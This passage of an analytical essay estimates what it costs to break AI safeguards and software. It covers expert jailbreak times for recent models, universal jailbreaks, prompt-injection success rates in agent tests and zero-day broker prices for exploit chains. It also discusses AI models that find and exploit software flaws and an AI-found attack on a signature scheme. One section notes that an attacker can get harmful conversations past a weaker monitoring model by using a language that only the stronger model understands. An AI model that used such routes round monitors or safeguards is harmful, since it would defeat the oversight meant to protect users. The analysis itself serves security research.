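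A weak correlation doesn't prove that ability has no effect. Developers spent different amounts on defence, which could hide a modest benefit from ability. It could also create the appearance of one, because companies with the money for the most capable models can also afford better safeguards.

Davies gives a comparison within a single model, which avoids this problem. The team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Size and training budget were identical, but the time needed differed thirtyfold, nearly as much as it did between the two models released six months apart.

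| What differed | Time for the easier target | Time for the harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Subject of the request, same model | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Developer, recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies attributes the difference between subjects to companies' decision to concentrate on biological misuse. Some of it may come from the subject itself, because, as AISI points out, a harmful topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block without refusing ordinary customers. Still, developers could have given similar models much weaker biological safeguards, and some did. The hundredfold spread of prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also suggests that developers' choices affect how hard a model is to break.

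Greater ability can create new weaknesses. AISI notes that a capable model may understand a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not, so an attacker can get a harmful conversation past the monitor by using it. Howe and colleagues cite 2024 research on attacks that exploit a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. These attacks often work better on larger models.

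Attack time is, as Davies says, "a pretty rough metric", because each figure comes from one team, whose members bring experience and tools from earlier attacks. A single lucky idea could shorten an attack from five hours to one. But luck alone probably doesn't explain differences of thirtyfold or more.

### What has happened in 2026

In a more recent test, AISI's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently in the same test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the result.

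Six hours is slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier comparison, but the earlier figure was for biological misuse, which companies had defended most heavily, so the difference doesn't show that models have become easier to break. In Davies's 2025 example, subjects outside biology took about ten minutes. If hacking was among them, six hours would be a large improvement, though the two figures may come from different companies' models.

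The GPT-5.5 result suggests that a skilled person who adapts to the target can be much cheaper than an automated search that doesn't. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 among its 1,500 prepared candidates, while AISI's experts made one in six hours. At $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labour, less than a tenth of the $14,200 lower bound that FAR.AI published for GPT-5.5's successor. However, OpenAI may have blocked AISI's jailbreak before FAR.AI ran its test, and the $1,200 excludes the experts' years of practice.

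Companies now run large searches themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, thirteen times the number used to find the cyclic exploit in Go, and on faster processors. At $1 to $2 an hour, the search would cost between $0.7 million and $1.4 million. To find a jailbreak that OpenAI missed, an attacker may have to search in places that this effort did not cover.

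GPT-6 Astra was both more capable and harder to attack than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a test by Gray Swan of attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or a file. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need on average about 48 attempts against Sol and 169 against Astra, or 3.5 times as many. In reality, some scenarios are much easier than others, so the number of attempts needed varies widely.

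The 1,810 attacks in this test came from competitions in the first months of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra existed. The test therefore shows that old attacks became less useful, and an attacker who practised on the new model would probably succeed more often. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks with automated attackers that adjust to the model's answers over several turns, and GPT-6 Astra again resisted them better than earlier models did. These attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training, which makes the result more convincing.

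OpenAI credits the improvement to new robustness training on examples from automated attackers. That fits AISI's view that investment matters most, but GPT-6 Astra is also much more capable than its predecessor, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of capability. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that the two may work together. If larger models learn more from each attack they train on, the same spending on safety should have more effect on a more capable model, but greater capability might add very little robustness without that spending.

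### Longer reasoning and stronger attackers

Developers can also use more computation for each answer. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and OpenAI says this helps models follow its safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. Howe and colleagues cite *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper by Wojciech Zaremba and others, as evidence that more computation while a model is answering can reliably improve robustness.

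If longer reasoning doubles the cost of an answer and triples the number of attempts an attacker needs, an attacker who pays for each query spends six times as much. As with Anthropic's filters, the developer also pays more to answer every ordinary user. Adversarial training is a one-off cost, so it becomes better value than longer reasoning as a model gets more popular, provided that the two give similar protection.

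The attacker's ability may matter too. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' rewriting attack, the attacking model was always the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Within ten queries, it succeeded on 99% of requests against the 0.5-billion-parameter version and 97% against an identical copy of itself, so a target as capable as the attacker was hardly any safer. But none of the targets was far more capable than the attacker, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weak model could break a much stronger one.

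Tests by humans provide some evidence about attacks on models more capable than the attacker. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, leading models overtook people with PhDs in the subject in 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in the models they tested. Their advantage in biology did not protect these models, because the testers only had to get past the safeguards.

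This may change if models become better than people at recognising manipulation. So far, attackers have improved as well. Davies says that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and expects attacks to keep getting more complex. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods replace most of the expert's work, the hours in AISI's comparisons will become a poor measure of cost, and the price of a jailbreak will depend more on computing and on how many queries a company allows before it closes the account.

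## What do bug bounties and zero-day prices say about the cost of finding flaws?

Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders for jailbreaks, following an older software industry practice called the bug bounty. Google has paid people for reporting flaws in its products since 2010. Other buyers want flaws that stay unfixed. They deal in *zero-days*, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, or exploits that use them. Both kinds of buyer publish the prices they offer. The cost of finding a flaw is harder to establish, because the price also depends on how badly somebody wants the flaw.

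### Two markets for the same flaw

In a bug bounty, a product's maker checks a reported flaw, rewards the person who reported it, and then sends users an update that removes it. Brokers such as Crowdfense and Operation Zero buy working exploits instead. According to SecurityWeek, the brokers typically sell these to government agencies or private organisations without telling the maker. An exploit would stop working against users who installed an update removing the flaw, so the broker is partly paying the finder to keep the flaw secret.

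A few buyers combine the two models. The security company Trend Micro runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws, uses the information in Trend Micro's products and always reports the flaws to the maker of the affected product. It pays less than other buyers, according to The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018), but sellers know that someone will fix the flaw. Brian Gorenc of the programme said in the same article that a government firing missiles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars would consider $100,000 a small sum for a good exploit.

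*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that governments and criminals pay about ten times as much as makers do. Much of the gap arises because a maker often needs only enough information to fix the flaw, while the other buyers want an exploit that works reliably. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the highest prices go to exploits that work remotely, need no action by the victim, work on several versions of the target and are unlikely to be noticed.

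The three large bounty programmes compare as follows.

| Maker | Total paid | People paid | Highest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | over $35 million from 2020 to late 2025 | over 800 | $2 million on offer, over $5 million with bonuses; several payments of $500,000 |
| Google | $17.1 million in 2025 | 747 | $250,000 paid for Chrome exploits |
| Microsoft | over $20 million from July 2025 to June 2026 | 562 | $250,000 on offer; largest payment $200,000 |

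Apple doubled its top bug bounty to $2 million in November 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that its total bounty payments rose more than 40% in a year to a record, and heise online's *Google* gives the exact figures. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports payments of $250,000 for flaws in Chrome, Google's browser.

Ordinary rewards are much smaller. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, Microsoft paid for 2,531 reports in its latest year. That averages about $7,900 per report. Google's payments average about $22,900 per person, though many of those people presumably sent in more than one report.

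The yearly totals don't reliably show whether flaws are getting more expensive. Microsoft's reviews put its payments at $13.7 million (Microsoft, 2022), $13.8 million (Microsoft, 2023) and $17 million (Microsoft, 2025). The rise to $20 million came while Microsoft was widening the programme to cover outside components, and more reports arrived as researchers began using AI. Fortune's *Here's how much Google paid out to security researchers last year* (2016) reported that Google paid just over $2 million in 2015, the year it added Android phones to its programme. A total can grow eightfold in ten years without any single flaw costing more, if the company pays for more kinds of flaw and more people look for them.

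### Why a phone takes several flaws

Apple offers its $2 million for an *exploit chain*, a series of exploits that each open the way for the next. Attackers need chains because phone makers divide their phones into compartments. An app normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area with little access to the rest of the phone. An attacker who finds a flaw in the web browser may be able to run code there but not reach the owner's messages or microphone. Escaping the sandbox takes another flaw, and gaining control of the operating system usually takes at least one more.

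Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveys public price lists as of early 2026, lists these same steps for the browser chains that Crowdfense buys. Crowdfense offers $2 million to $3 million for a full Chrome chain that needs one click from the victim. A *zero-click* chain, which needs no action from the victim, is worth more because the victim can't avoid it by being careful.

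Apple pays much more for exploits that complete the later steps of an attack. It pays up to $300,000 for one that runs code in the part of the browser that handles web pages and then escapes its sandbox. The maximum rises to $1 million if the exploit can then run any program with any permissions, and to $2 million if it does so without a click. Apple also pays for single steps, or for several that don't connect, but proportionally less.

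### The price of a remote iPhone compromise

Brokers have advertised for iPhone exploits since 2015, when Zerodium became one of the first to publish a price list. All Global News' *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* gives most of the prices below, and Security Affairs gives Zerodium's 2019 price. The last column adjusts for inflation using the US consumer price index, which rose by about 32% between 2015 and 2024.

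| Year | Buyer | Highest offer for an iPhone | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million | $1.3 million |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3.7 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $7 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million, for any smartphone | $19.5 million |

From 2015 to 2024, the top offer rose sevenfold in cash and 5.3-fold after inflation, or about 20% a year. But this series switches from Zerodium to Crowdfense, which was already offering more. Crowdfense's offer rose 1.9-fold after inflation between 2018 and 2024, or about 11% a year. That is probably the better estimate because it follows a single buyer. The published descriptions are also too brief to confirm that every broker wanted the same thing.

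All of these prices are advertised maximums. SC Magazine's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* puts the 2024 offer for iPhone exploits at $5 million to $7 million and the total budget at $30 million, enough for only four purchases at the top price. Security Affairs reports that the programme's payouts start at $10,000. Ablon and Bogart heard that sellers and brokers often exaggerate their prices to people who might publish them, but one research firm told them it charged three to five times what Zerodium advertised. In 2017, most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and very few reached $1 million.

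### How much work goes into an exploit?

Direct evidence about effort is rare, because people who develop exploits for governments don't usually discuss their work. Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private group of exploit developers that they call BUSBY. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and for 159 of them Ablon and Bogart could measure the time from finding a flaw to having a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, and a tenth took more than 90 days. The slowest took 955 days, though probably nobody worked on it that whole time.

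The records don't show how long the researchers searched before they found each flaw. Ablon and Bogart put that question to six teams, companies and individuals involved in exploit development, whose estimates averaged about a month. They then calculated the cost of the labour. A developer on $150,000 a year costs an employer about 40% more than that, or $210,000, which is about $805 for each of 261 working days. A month of searching and 22 days of development contain about 37.2 working days between them, so an exploit costs

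37.2 × $805 ≈ $30,000

This is the cost of a successful search. Ablon and Bogart say that it leaves out failed searches, which Schechter's "cost to break" includes. Another figure in Ablon and Bogart's study helps account for those failures. One team said that each of its researchers ships about four working exploits a year. Dividing the full $210,000 by four gives $52,500 per exploit, which covers failed searches, holidays and flaws that turned out to be useless.

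BUSBY's records suggest a lower output. Its 21 researchers were active for an average of 3.85 years and produced about 200 exploits, or roughly 2.5 per researcher per year. At that rate, an exploit costs about $83,000. The true cost is probably somewhat lower, because BUSBY withheld some exploits that were too sensitive to share.

Either estimate is close to what governments were paying for most exploits at the time, so the price of an ordinary exploit in the 2010s was a fair guide to the cost of the labour. It's less clear that this holds for a phone chain, because BUSBY's exploits were mainly for Windows and Linux. Only three were for Android, and the list of platforms doesn't include the iPhone. The only newer statement about effort comes from Apple, which says that the chains in mercenary spyware, sold mostly to governments, "cost millions of dollars to develop". Apple gives no breakdown,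 and it benefits if its phones look hard to attack.

An exploit's owner also has to worry about how long it will last. BUSBY's exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before somebody else found and disclosed the flaw (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found that a constant 14.5% annual risk of discovery fitted the data reasonably well.

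A chain of flaws has a shorter average life than a single flaw. If a chain depends on three flaws, each with an independent 14.5% yearly risk, the combined risk is 43.5% a year and its average life is 1/0.435, or about 2.3 years. To replace a flaw that no longer works, the owner must keep searching or hold spares. A separate RAND analysis found shorter lives even for single flaws, averaging about three years in IT infrastructure and less in other kinds of software.

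### Why a $7 million chain may not cost $7 million to find

Finding three flaws at $52,500 to $83,000 each would cost about $160,000 to $250,000 in labour. Crowdfense's $7 million is about 28 to 44 times as much. Flaws in a modern iPhone are surely harder to find than most of BUSBY's were, but there are other reasons for the gap.

Demand can push the price of an exploit above the cost of finding it. In 2016, the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into a single locked iPhone, and Ablon and Bogart think the FBI's urgent need drove up the price. They conclude that most of the price of a zero-day comes from its value to the buyer and the shortage of supply. If thousands of people could build an iPhone chain, they would undercut each other until the price fell towards the cost of the work. Very few people can, so the price depends more on the buyer's budget. Buyers also decide what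 to purchase and how much to pay regardless of whether the exploit took a week or a year to develop.

Expected lifetime matters as well. Suppose an exploit is worth V a year to its owner for as long as it works, and the yearly risk of losing it is h. Its expected total value is V/h. At BUSBY's average life of 6.9 years, that comes to 6.9V. The exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so by the same formula they were worth about a fifth as much, even if they had taken just as long to develop. (BUSBY seems to have bought only five, which makes the 1.4 years a shaky figure.)

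The price also compensates the seller for giving up other sales. Crowdfense pays its top prices for exclusive exploits, so the seller can't offer the same one to a second broker or claim Apple's reward. A seller may also want extra money for the legal risk, or for the damage to their reputation if the exploit is found on a journalist's phone.

### A reward that nobody claims

Schechter's lower limit on the cost of breaking a system is the reward at which reports of new flaws stop. To avoid overpaying, the system's maker starts with a low reward and raises it over time. In an example from Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004), the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour, reaching $436 after 14 days without a report. When someone claims the reward, it drops back to $100.

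A person who finds a flaw when the reward is $150 would like to wait until the reward reaches $1,000, but somebody else may report the same flaw first. If competition is strong, people report flaws soon after the reward covers their costs, and the payments stay close to the cost of finding the next flaw.

Large companies still receive bug reports. Microsoft paid for 2,531 in a year, at an average of $7,900 each, which suggests that someone can usually find a flaw somewhere in its products for a few thousand dollars. That average isn't the price of taking over a Windows computer, because most of these flaws are presumably minor and many reports would need a lot more work to become usable exploits.

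Two of Apple's rewards fit Schechter's description better. Apple now offers $100,000 for a complete way around Gatekeeper, which checks programs before a Mac runs them, if it works without any action by the user. It also offers $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage. Nobody has ever reported the first or demonstrated the second. If the rewards remain unclaimed for years, Schechter's argument implies that each attack costs more than its reward.

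The argument fails for the iPhone, however. Until November 2025, Apple offered up to $1 million for a zero-click chain. During those years, it also saw spyware attack its customers with sophisticated chains, whose builders had found the flaws and decided not to report them. Ozment pointed out in 2004 that a maker won't hear about a flaw that is worth more to somebody else than the reward. Crowdfense offers $7 million, so an unclaimed $2 million reward from Apple is weak evidence that an iPhone chain costs more than $2 million to find.

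Crowdfense's $7 million offer for an iPhone exploit chain is an upper limit on the cost to break if someone has accepted it. If nobody has, the cost may well be higher. Brokers don't normally announce which offers people have accepted, so a published offer could be an upper limit or something closer to a lower one.

Ozment also doubts that makers could afford the scheme. A company that guarantees $20,000 for each flaw has to keep paying after release, because new flaws turn up when customers use the product in ways that the testers never tried. At $20,000 each, Microsoft's 2,531 reports would have cost it about $51 million, two and a half times what it paid. An engineer could also plant a flaw and split the reward with an outsider. And because each repair is public, the company that pays for the most reports may seem to have the worst software.

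Eric Rescorla, whose work Ozment discusses, raises a deeper objection. If a product has so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one, repairing the reported ones barely reduces the attackers' supply. Rising rewards would also stop working, because someone with a flaw could wait for more money with little fear that a rival would find it too. Ozment assumed the opposite, that some flaws are easier to find than others and most searchers find those first.

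BUSBY's records partly support Rescorla. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in its collection. The lifetime estimate gives a higher yearly risk, 14.5%, partly because the 5.7% is a share of a total that includes flaws whose status Ablon and Bogart couldn't establish. At either rate, a private collection shrinks slowly, but over the full 14 years outsiders found about 40% of BUSBY's flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, about a computer model of the zero-day market, argues that makers would reduce attackers' stocks of flaws more efficiently by paying for better search tools than by trying to outbid brokers for individual ones.

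### An iPhone chain and Apple's research budget

To get something like a cost ratio for the iPhone, the top price for a chain can stand in for discovery cost and Apple's yearly research spending for building cost. Apple's annual report for 2024 gives about $31.4 billion for research and development. Crowdfense's highest offer for an iPhone exploit that year was $7 million:

$7 million / $31.4 billion ≈ 0.02%

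In Go, the cyclic exploit took about 10% as much compute as training KataGo, so this ratio is several hundred times smaller. But Apple's research budget is far too large a denominator for a fair comparison, because it also pays for processors, cameras, headsets and many other things that have little to do with keeping attackers out of an iPhone. Apple doesn't publish its security spending, but if it were 1% of the research budget, or $314 million, the ratio would be 2.2%. Apple's bounties alone averaged about $7 million a year from 2020 to 2025, and a top-priced chain costs about 100% of that.

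A single year's budget also leaves out what Apple spent on earlier iPhones, whose designs and code the current ones inherit. Including that spending would make the ratio smaller. So would using labour cost instead of price, since $160,000 for three flaws is about 0.0005% of the 2024 research budget. Counting the attacker's other costs would make the ratio larger, because the $7 million buys only the exploit. A government that wants to spy on people for several years also has to pay for the spyware, the staff to run it, and replacement exploits when Apple's updates break the chain.

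The trend is more useful than the level. Apple spent about $8.1 billion on research in 2015 and $14.2 billion in 2018, so the top offers in those years were 0.012% and 0.021% of the budget. The increase between those two years may only reflect the switch from Zerodium's price to Crowdfense's. From 2018 to 2024, with the same broker, the ratio hardly moved. Using the formula for cost elasticity, with price in place of cost, Crowdfense's two offers give

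log(7/3) / log(31.4/14.2) ≈ 1.1

An elasticity of about 1 means the price of breaking an iPhone rose roughly in proportion to Apple's research spending. If discovery costs followed prices, iPhone exploits became much more expensive to find, but not relative to Apple's research budget. Two advertised prices can't establish this, and prices could also have risen because buyers had more money to spend, even if exploit chains were no harder to find.

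### Harder phones or richer buyers?

Brokers and makers usually say prices rise because security has improved. In September 2019, Zerodium raised its offer for a zero-click Android exploit chain to $2.5 million, above its iPhone price for the first time. It said that work by Google and Samsung had made full Android chains very hard and slow to develop. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites people in the industry who attribute later increases to the work becoming more complex.

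When Zerodium raised its Android price in 2019, it also cut its offer for iPhone chains that need a click, citing market trends. Governments having more money for phone exploits would not easily explain this, because both prices should then have gone up. A glut of one-click iPhone exploits and a shortage of Android ones would explain both changes, but a shortage may be temporary. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions, thought the release of Android 10 was also a likely cause. A new version can break existing exploits without making new ones permanently harder to find. By 2024, Crowdfense was again offering more for iPhone exploits than for Android ones.

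Other price jumps are too sudden to be explained by better phone security. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its top offer for Android and iPhone chains a hundredfold in one announcement, from $200,000 to $20 million. It cited high demand and said that the end user was a country outside NATO. Advanced Security Solutions' $20 million offer in 2025 was nearly three times what Crowdfense had offered a year earlier, and it also looks like a new buyer's attempt to attract attention.

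Buyers do seem to have more to spend. Crowdfense advertised a budget of $10 million in 2018 and $15 million in 2019, according to Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million*, and $30 million in 2024. Its top iPhone price rose 2.3-fold from 2018 to 2024 while the budget tripled. The broker's advertised 2024 budget was almost as large as the US government's reported spending on exploits in 2013, which was $25 million, or about $34 million in 2024 dollars. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China, and governments that see them this way will pay well above the cost of labour.

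Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about specific defences. Ablon and Bogart give one example, involving the stack and the heap, two areas of memory that programs use. Before 2007, BUSBY's developers mostly exploited the stack because it is simpler. Software makers then added protections for the stack, and the developers moved to the heap, which had fewer. By 2010 the heap had more protections too. Throughout, BUSBY produced memory exploits at about the same rate and spent about as long on each.

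A major round of hardening changed what attackers did without measurably slowing them down. The records are better evidence than any price list because they measure time directly, but they leave out search time, which may have gone up. They also cover only one skilled group, whose members could have improved as fast as the defences did, and the protections of that period were weaker than those in current phones.

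Hardening can also raise the cost by adding links to the chain. Ablon and Bogart note that some protections force a developer to find or build another exploit to get past them. Apple's recent changes to its browser work partly in this way. Apple blocked thousands of internal connections between the part that handles web pages and the rest of the system, any of which might have given an attacker a way out of the sandbox. If a fourth flaw takes as long to find as each of the first three, it adds a third to the labour. By the earlier calculation, a fourth link also shortens the chain's average life from 2.3 years to 1.7.

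Apple has since raised its maximum reward for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million. Apple says its defences have made working exploits much more difficult and time-consuming to develop. But in the same revision, it lowered its rewards for kinds of attack that it rarely sees in practice, however hard they may be, so the rewards don't depend on difficulty alone.

The price increases since 2015 probably come from both causes. The steadier part, perhaps the 11% a year in Crowdfense's own offers, could plausibly reflect harder targets. The leaps to $20 million almost certainly reflect demand from buyers. Apple's newest defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, could provide a cleaner test. It protects the iPhone 17 against many memory exploits, and Apple calls it the biggest memory-safety improvement ever made to a consumer operating system. If a broker quoted separate prices for exploits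 against the iPhone 17 and against an older model running the same software, the same clients would be bidding for both, so most of the difference would be due to the defence.

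## Has AI made software flaws cheaper to find?

The labour estimates from the 2010s, roughly $52,500 to $83,000 for each working exploit, are for people searching by hand. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with unusual skill at hacking, and published the cost of some of its searches. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $50, and the whole search it was part of cost up to $20,000.

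### One run and a thousand runs

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the searches worked. The model first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy could read the code and run the program. A final copy checked the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

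They did about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, at an average of $20 or less each. The successful run cost $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. Schechter's "cost to break" includes failed searches, so by that measure finding this flaw cost closer to $20,000, or 400 times as much.

The $20,000 search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, they cost an average of $500 each. An attacker who would accept any of them should expect to pay roughly $500. One who needs a flaw as serious as the worst should expect to pay about $20,000, and a second search of that size might not find one.

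An AI model's search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. Researchers had already tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. The model still found several important flaws, and a 16-year-old one that Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

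These are mostly prices for finding flaws, and a flaw is often hard to turn into an exploit. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Several thousand scans of Linux found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the system's layered defences stopped the model from exploiting any of them from outside. It did write exploits that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it, often by combining two to four flaws.

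The only published costs for complete exploits are for flaws that were already public. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. The two they describe cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took less than a day. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each working exploit cost at most about $2,000 to $4,000 on average, counting the failures.

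The exploit developers that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into an exploit. That is about 16 working days, or $12,600 at their estimate of $805 a day, so the model seems to have been at least three to six times cheaper at this step. The comparison is rough because the human figures are for 2002 to 2016, when targets were easier, while both of the model's exploits need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant.

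The usage bill also leaves out human labour. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people must still direct these models and check their findings. An attacker may need less of this labour than a researcher. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

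Token prices have since fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Pluralsight's *What is Claude Mythos?*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 and $40 for a later model in the same line. At those prices, the $20,000 search of OpenBSD would now cost $6,400 if it used the same number of tokens.

### What did $152 buy in the AI Cyber Challenge?

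DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 and repaired 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties that range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

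The comparison is misleading because the $152 that Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* is the cost per successful task, not per flaw. A successful task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking these together. One flaw could therefore count several times for one team, and again for every other team that found it.

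Carney puts total spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 25 real flaws that the systems found in addition to the planted ones, where DARPA had originally counted 18. Spread over all 79 distinct flaws, the total comes to about $4,500 each, thirty times the advertised figure. That $4,500 includes the cost of repairs and is still less than the $7,900 Microsoft pays for an average report.

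Ordinary software has no planted flaws. Dividing the whole bill by the 25 real flaws gives $14,400 each, which is too high because much of the money was spent looking for the planted ones. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems. DARPA put the competition's total prizes at more than $29 million, but the teams have released their systems as open source, so the next user doesn't have to pay for that work.

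Older tools could have found many of the planted flaws for less. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the parts of each program that contained flaws, which gave it a large advantage, and it found 34 of the 63. The whole test took 8,906 processor-hours. At an assumed five cents an hour, that is about $445, or $13 per flaw found.

The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, which can work out what input a program expects. In 15 of the 22 cases, the challenge also showed the systems which code had recently changed. Fuzzers could already find some flaws cheaply, so the models mainly extended automatic search to flaws that used to need a human reader.

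The competition also gives a rough ratio of search cost to building cost for software. The 24 programs that Zhang and colleagues analysed contain about 9.6 million lines of code. If a line costs $10 to write and test, which is only a guess, the programs cost about $96 million to build, and the seven teams' searches together cost 0.4% of that.

### A clear jump in exploiting, a less clear one in finding

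Mythos Preview's low prices don't show that it finds flaws more cheaply than earlier models did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. At the same cost per attempt, each exploit would be about 90 times cheaper, but this ratio is very uncertain because the earlier model succeeded only twice, and the test left out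 the browser's sandbox.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to the model, came with up to $100 million in usage credits. The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if the organisations spent five times as much on searching, each flaw cost them more to find than before. Epoch AI therefore thinks it's unclear how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

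Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several other AI tools. Curl may have had few flaws left, so the result is weak evidence about the model, but it does suggest that earlier tools could find most of the flaws.

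Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may lie in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. This could reduce costs a lot. Suppose an expert paid $805 a day needs one day to check a report. If 94% of reports are real, checking costs about $860 per real flaw. If only 10% are real, it costs $8,050, which is probably more than the search itself cost.

### HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI developed HAWK, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

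Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, and the usage cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, oversaw the work for a week and mostly advised on how to organise the project.

The attack recovers the secret key for a small version of HAWK in about 2³⁸ steps instead of the expected 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the security their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported.

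Nobody seems to have published what HAWK cost to design or review, and its two years of review weren't necessarily two years of full-time work. The table shows the ratio for three hypothetical amounts of labour, at $200,000 per researcher-year.

| Design and review combined | Building cost | $100,000 attack as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 researcher-years | $400,000 | 25% |
| 10 researcher-years | $2 million | 5% |
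| 40 researcher-years | $8 million | 1.3% |

The middle row is probably the closest to the truth, but any of the three is possible. Even at 1.3%, the attack cost far more relative to its target than the Grok jailbreaks did. HAWK is a short mathematical design with few places where a mistake could go unnoticed, and specialists had been looking for one.

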